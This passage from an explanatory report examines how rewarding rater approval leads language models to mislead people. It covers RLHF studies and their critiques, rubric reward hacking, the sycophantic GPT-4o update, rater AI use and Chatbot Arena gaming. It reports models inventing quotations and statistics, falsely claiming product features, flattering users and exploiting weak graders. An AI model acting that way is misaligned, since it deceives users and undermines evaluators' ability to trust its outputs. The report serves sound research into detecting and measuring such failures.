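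The real figures were probably worse, because this example assumes that evaluators' approval of right answers didn't change. If half the answers were right both before and after training, a 6.0-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors would mean that evaluators approved about 22 points more of the wrong answers and 10 points fewer of the right ones. An error rate of 58.5% is also higher than the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way question.

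Evaluators made more errors on the trained model's output even though they spent at least as much time on it. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The problem was also widespread, with error rates rising for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right and evaluators' false approvals rose much less, so the choice of reward seems to matter rather than training itself.

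The trained model defended its wrong answers better. It supported one wrong answer, about open-access journals, with invented quotations full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but it was often irrelevant or contradicted the model's answer. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

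The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but little better than chance on their own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a failure means only that the probe didn't transfer to a new task. The model's internal activity might still distinguish true claims from false ones.

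### How far the result generalises

Both models were small even for 2024, and the time limit was severe. A 3,800-word passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so most evaluators could only skim it. The study didn't vary the limit, so it can't show how many false approvals more time would have prevented.

Wen and colleagues chose the programming reward because evaluators in a pilot wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, rather than training a reward model on people's labels. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63), so it is a reasonable imitation of raters who rely on simple tests. But because Wen and colleagues chose a reward with the evaluators' known weakness, the experiment can't show how often ordinary labels would teach a model to exploit that weakness.

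The results on confidence are also hard to interpret. Under the programming pay scheme, an evaluator who thinks a verdict has probability p of being right expects to earn 1 + 8p dollars by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p dollars by claiming 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever p is above one in six, so an evaluator trying to maximise earnings would always claim it. The pay scheme affects the approval figures less, because the evaluator would still earn most by choosing the likelier verdict.

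Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the study's code and raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. During training, neither question-answering reward model saw the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When the critics reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

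A model that sees only part of a passage can't learn to answer correctly, so training can only make it sound more convincing. The critics therefore gave the full passages to both a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the general reward model, and had Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages as before, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

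According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had left out the information by design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. This is true of some rating work, such as judging long research reports. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard and didn't mention the cuts, so readers could not tell how much the result depended on them.

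The critique doesn't overturn the finding about people. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining wrong answers were. Evaluators could approve a larger share of wrong answers while their approval became a better sign that an answer was right. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, evaluators approved 80% of right answers both times, and their approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as in the original study, the share of approved answers that are right would rise from 62% to 75%. That share would rise even though each remaining error was harder to catch, because wrong answers would fall from 51% to 28% of all answers.

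The original study is therefore good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards persuasion and gives a model little chance to be right, but poor evidence of how often this happens in well-run training. The critics accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has had this effect in deployed products. The best-known example is the 2025 update to GPT-4o.

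### Sales advice and persuasion

In later experiments, models were given the facts, but rewarding approval still led them to make false claims. In the shopping study described earlier, Liang and colleagues also scored the simulated customers' purchases during training: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose steadily, but the purchase score fell below zero, meaning the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing.

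In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the information a chatbot had about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted. The chatbot usually had the information it needed to answer correctly.

| What the model's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
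| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If half of the products have the feature and the model's information is complete, a claim that a product has it is true 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts faithfully, rather than become confused about them.

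These were small Llama models, and no human had approved the false claims during training. But human raters may not be good at spotting such language. When the researchers asked people to identify empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and similar faults in chatbots' answers, they agreed little with one another (alpha was 0.03 to 0.18).

Using more sceptical raters may not solve the problem. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models argued for conviction in cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The reward was mainly how far a second player's stated probability of conviction rose over three rounds. According to an AI judge, training made false information, misrepresentation and pressure more common, and the effect was larger when the second player was harder to persuade. If the same holds for people, a developer who hires more sceptical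 raters but gives them no way to check claims could reward more fabrication.

### Models that learn to satisfy a rubric

Rubrics might seem harder to game because a grader has to find specific points in an answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with an AI grader marking each criterion as met or not. Three stronger models from different developers then marked the same answers, but their marks weren't used in training.

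One experiment compared training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with a three-member panel on 83% of criteria. During training, the weak grader's scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met between two checks, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

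That percentage can rise without any extra gaming. Suppose the grader wrongly credits 39 new criteria at every check. If the model really meets 61 others early on, 39% of the new credits are wrong. If it later meets only 21 new ones, the figure rises to 65% with the same number of mistakes. The diverging scores are better evidence of gaming, since random mistakes in both directions would cancel out instead of steadily raising the weak grader's total. The model's results on HealthBench, the set of medical rubrics described earlier, also peaked partway through training with the weak grader and then lost a quarter of the gain.

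In about a third of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. In others, the grader credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

Even with accurate grading, the answers that did better on the rubric were not the ones the panel preferred without it. In the medical experiment with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

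The rubrics help explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A rubric can list facts that an answer should include, but not every falsehood it should leave out. The researchers note that this is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once. A direct test would increase the weight on avoiding errors and repeat the training.

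Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, earns high scores less reliably. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's faults before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in an AI judge to see when a model starts exploiting them.

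### A before-and-after test

A developer can test for this problem by measuring, before and after training, how much raters approve of the model's answers and how well those answers meet an independent standard. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, which were held out of training. New raters judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and each rater sees each prompt only once. Other people, or a separate procedure, then score the same answers against the standard.

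Raters' approval alone doesn't show that a model's output is accurate, even when the raters are blinded. In *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), three outside annotators compared slides from before and after training, with 150 cases for each of two models. They preferred the overall quality of the trained versions in 66.9% and 71.8% of cases. This is good evidence that the slides looked better to people, but the comparison didn't separately measure whether their content was as accurate as before.

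Results should report approval rates for good and bad answers separately. Suppose training raises the overall approval rate from 60% to 70% and the share of good answers from 50% to 60%. If raters approve 80% of good answers both before and after training, their approval of bad answers has risen from 40% to 55%. The model has improved, but its remaining bad answers have become harder to catch. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in approval of bad answers would require about 390 bad answers from each version of the model, many more than Wen and colleagues had.

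Testing at several points during training is better than testing only at the end, since quality can rise and then fall. Training a third version on the independent standard itself, where possible, helps show whether errors become harder to spot after any training or only after training for raters' approval. Raters who aren't told which model wrote an answer may still recognise the trained model by its longer answers or its headings.

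### Choosing a standard when there is no answer key

On open-ended tasks, the developer has to build the standard, and each option covers only part of what makes an answer good.

| Standard | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with ample time and access to sources | Overall quality, including errors that ordinary raters miss | Expensive, and a persuasive answer may mislead them too |
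| Checks on individual claims | Whether citations exist and figures match their sources | Misses tone, judgement and omissions |
| Later outcomes | Whether the advice got users what they wanted | Slow, and sensitive to luck |
| People's decisions | Whether an answer helps people decide correctly | Needs decisions with known right answers |
| A separate panel of AI judges | Quality on many answers at low cost | May share blind spots with the raters or the training judge |

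Checking claims is often the easiest place to start. An answer with invented references looks just like a well-sourced one until somebody looks the references up, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that systems for collecting preferences skip this expensive step. A developer could pay to check a few hundred answers even if checking every training label would cost too much. Planted errors can supplement these checks, but they don't show which errors training has made more persuasive.

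Some researchers have made people's decisions the target of training. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people used a model's explanations to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. People were right an estimated 63.7% of the time with the new method, compared with 55.1% with the best alternative. An explanation that people like but leads them to the wrong verdict would score badly on this measure. In the loan example, a developer could describe a borrower's finances, show people the chatbot's advice and check whether they pick the option that costs the borrower least.

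AI panels need checking against people. The three AI judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but the researchers couldn't rule out faults that the panel shared with the training graders. A developer could ask experts to judge a sample of the answers on which the panel and the raters disagree, plus some on which they agree. The second group is needed because a mistake shared by the panel and the raters would appear only there.

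The closest thing to a standard for judging a poem or story may be the considered opinion of readers who have more time than the raters had. These readers could read the work twice, a week apart, and say whether they would still choose it. If they prefer a trained model's poems at first but not on the second reading, the model has probably learned to write poems that impress people only briefly.

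Any standard can become less reliable when a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between models. A developer who tries 50 training recipes and keeps the one that does best with the expert panel has begun to select for answers that please that panel. The final comparison therefore needs experts or checks that played no part in choosing the model.

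## Reports from working systems

Most of what outsiders know about commercial rating work comes from journalists, leaked documents and companies' accounts of their own mistakes. These reports cover conditions that experiments seldom reproduce, such as a workforce of thousands, changing rules and the risk of being fired. They can also reveal behaviour that few experimenters would think to test, such as raters deliberately picking the worse answer. But they rarely include an error rate and their sources are not a representative sample, so they can show that a problem exists but usually not how common it is. Recently fired contractors have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones, and companies decide what to publish about their failures.

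### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published two reports on the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), described hundreds of contractors who read real users' conversations, then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Internal documents showed the contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

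OpenAI contractors who review ChatGPT chats check whether a reply answers the question and look for condescension, emojis, flattery and stock AI phrasing, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's findings. The work pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the rules constantly change and often conflict.

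Changes to the guidelines can make careful raters look unreliable. If the guidelines favour brevity in March and warmth in April, a rater who follows them may give the same pair of responses opposite labels. A reward model trained on both months' labels would learn a mixture that matches neither version of the guidelines. Storing the guideline version with each label would let the developer separate the two sets of labels later.

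Project Lily's contractors also don't grade accuracy, beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and Tech Times UK infers that other teams check it. Splitting the work this way is reasonable, but a reviewer following these rules could give full marks to the loan answer with the outdated interest rate, so the developer would have to combine the ratings with a separate accuracy check before training on them.

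Reviewers reportedly also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. This could help them judge what the user wanted, which raters did poorly in the earlier test where they saw only part of a conversation. It also reduces users' privacy. OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove personal information, but acknowledges that some sensitive details get through.

### Contractors who use AI or sabotage their labels

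*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Cox interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI, saying they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. This contractor shared what looked like a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

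Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI. Mercor replied that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment, according to an extract in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

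Some contractors review the work of others for signs of AI use. An internal document tells them to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and bans AI-detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They mustn't reveal what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

If most contractors are honest, even good reviewers will accuse many innocent people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers suspect 70 of them, along with 5% of the 900 who don't. Then 45 of the 115 suspects (39%) would be innocent. Keeping the reasons for suspicion secret would also make it harder for those 45 to defend themselves.

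Most clues that a contractor used a chatbot appear only in written work. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on its choice leaves no text to examine, so reviewers may catch many copied comments but miss most copied preference labels.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. In the interview excerpt on Slashdot, the contractor says it feels like "getting paid to make AI worse", but doubts it matters much when hundreds of others rate answers too.

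One rater who deliberately gives bad labels has little effect in a large pool. If 70% of raters prefer answer A and one rater in 100 reverses every choice, A still gets 69.6% of the labels. On a specialist project with ten raters, one such rater would lower A's share to 66%. The risk is greater when each pair of answers gets only one label, because no other vote can outweigh a bad one. Golden questions should expose someone who always picks the worst answer, but may miss someone who does it occasionally.

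### How many online workers use AI

The dismissals don't show what share of raters use AI. The closest measurements come from surveys of online workers, who answered questions rather than comparing chatbot answers. The newest survey, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), asked people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. It classed people as suspected AI users if they both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI.

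On a five-minute version of the survey, researchers suspected 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Because the samples were so small, the true rates could be from about 2% to 19% on Prolific and 70% to 93% on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

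Earlier estimates of AI use among participants vary widely, partly because the methods differ. Xu and Malkin cite estimates that 21% of focus-group participants and 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarization task used AI. In another study they cite, 34% of survey participants admitted to using it.

Simple measures against AI use had mixed results. When people on Prolific were asked not to use AI, the number suspected of using it fell from four to none, which could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led 29.4% of participants to give useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and at least 27.5% still seemed to use AI.

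The suspected AI users also did worse on a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood the survey, with 67.4% answering correctly compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin found that every chatbot they tried answered it correctly, and they think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. A rater could similarly choose A or B at random and have a chatbot write a convincing reason, and a reviewer who read only the reason might approve the random label.

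Speed may also be a poor clue that someone used AI. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet 28 of 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written responses in their own studies named unusually fast work as a sign (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*).

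Those 44 were among 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written responses, so the figure doesn't mean that 44% of workers use AI. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed AI use (60%), which suggests that others were missing cases. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect responses, but 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to answer parts of it.

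AI agents that control a web browser could make the clicks themselves. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them on a survey in February 2026, Google's Gemini agent refused to complete it in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed it in 35 of 90 and Perplexity's agent in 28. When the survey explicitly asked for answers from real people, Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed it seven times.

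### How copied labels can raise agreement

If several raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, their labels will match because they come from one source. Suppose two people who judge for themselves agree on a share h of pairs, and a person agrees with the chatbot on a share m. If each rater copies the chatbot on a randomly chosen share s of pairs, and the chatbot always gives the same verdict, the two raters agree on

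s² + 2s(1 − s)m + (1 − s)²h

The three terms cover pairs on which both raters copy, only one does, and neither does. With h at 70% and m at 65%, agreement changes as follows:

| Labels copied from the chatbot | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| 10% | 69.4% |
| 30% | 70.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 87.6% |
| All | 100% |

A developer who monitored agreement between raters would see almost no change until well over 30% of the labels were copied from the chatbot. Beyond that point, both this agreement and test-retest agreement would rise, so the data would seem to improve as it lost human judgement. If the chatbot favours longer answers, every copied label shares that bias. If the chatbot is a version of the model in training, the model is partly being rewarded for matching its own preferences.

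*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which AI suggestions strongly increased agreement among raters, even though the raters were free to reject them. Groups of five annotators marked which themes appeared in quotes from community discussions in New York. Some groups saw labels that GPT-4 suggested, displayed in one of three ways.

| Share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also chose | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
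|---|---|---|
| At least three of five annotators | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show. With the suggestions, annotators found 19 quotes in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, compared with four without them. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the unaided human labels and 0.79 against those made with its help. The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, because some suggestions may have alerted annotators to themes they had missed.

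On some tasks, copying from AI might improve a crowd worker's labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from language models, crowd workers and other human annotators. The models' agreement with the other annotators closely tracked those annotators' agreement with one another. The crowd workers' agreement was consistently lower, but they labelled only 20 texts. This is a good argument for using AI openly on such tasks, but a much weaker one when a developer wants to know what people prefer. A developer who wants an AI's opinion can get it directly, without paying a rater $50 an hour.

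### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure in a deployed product involved ordinary users rather than paid raters. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

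Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that can happen, suppose the original training scored a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two changes each shifted the difference by 0.25 points in favour of the flattering answer. The frank answer would still score 0.15 points higher after either change alone, but 0.1 points lower after both.

Users' thumbs-up data is a plausible cause of the flattery, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no results for a version trained without that data, so outsiders can't tell how much the data contributed.

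OpenAI's tests before the launch generally had good results, but none of those it required for a launch specifically measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results with the old model's. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users liked the new model, as one would expect if training had taught it to please them.

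Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were about its tone and style rather than sycophancy as such. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' unease was justified this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so the episode can't show how reliable such doubts are.

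OpenAI promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight and let some users try models early. The Project Lily contractors who now check replies for flattery may also be a safeguard, since they follow written rules and aren't the people being flattered.

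### Disputes over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. Anyone can enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a strong incentive to please these voters.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that a few developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised a model's score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into a 64% win rate. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared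 less often than its rivals.

Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may submit as many versions as it likes, as long as Arena has the capacity, and that larger developers naturally submit more. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, argued that the 100-point effect depended entirely on how much random variation the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation of 50 identical versions produced an effect about a tenth as large.

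Arena's published figures suggest that luck could matter somewhat more than that for models with few votes. Two submissions of the same model scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of 27 and about 20 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard errors are roughly 14 and 10 points, and they would shrink with more votes. With errors of this size, the best of 20 identical versions would score 19 to 26 points too high on average, as if it won about 53% of votes against an equal model.

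If the versions really differ, the best one may deserve its higher score, at least from Arena's voters. But the score is misleading if the developer releases a different version. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and arranged to add the public version to the site. Arena's current rules, updated in April 2026, require developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the tested model until it can test the public version.

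Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret the gain as the model fitting Arena rather than improving in general. Some of the gain could still be real skill at answering such prompts, and some could be style, since Arena's voters tend to reward headings and lists. Testing the same models on very different tasks would help separate these explanations.

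Some voters may be dishonest. Suppose two models are equally good, but 5% of the votes between them come from people who always support the first. The first model would win 52.5% of the time and score about 17 points higher, nearly as much as the luckiest of 20 identical versions would gain. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but it can't stop someone who recognises a model's style. The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many such votes there are.

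### Time pressure and unfamiliar subjects

Paid raters may make mistakes because of how companies organise their work. In September 2025, the Guardian reported on the people who rate Google's AI. GlobalLogic, one of the main contractors, divides raters into "generalist raters" and "super raters", according to the text reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Poor ratings could still do indirect damage if Google used those measurements to decide which model to release.

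AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes similar work for Outlier, which Scale AI owns. A worker there questions AI systems and judges their answers for correctness, conciseness and suitability. Most people can tell whether an answer is concise, but they may lack the knowledge to judge whether it is correct. A generalist who gets a question about drug doses can research it, which takes time, or can quickly guess or ask a chatbot.

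Reading two 600-word answers takes about five minutes at 250 words a minute. A rater who has ten minutes per comparison is left with five to check the facts, choose an answer and explain why. At $50 an hour, that comparison costs $8.33 and a half-hour comparison costs $25, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between three quick labels and one well-checked label.

A developer could measure how much the extra time helps by planting errors in some responses, randomly giving raters 10 or 30 minutes for the same pairs, and comparing how many errors each group finds. It could also let raters skip subjects they don't know without losing pay, since otherwise they have a reason to guess.
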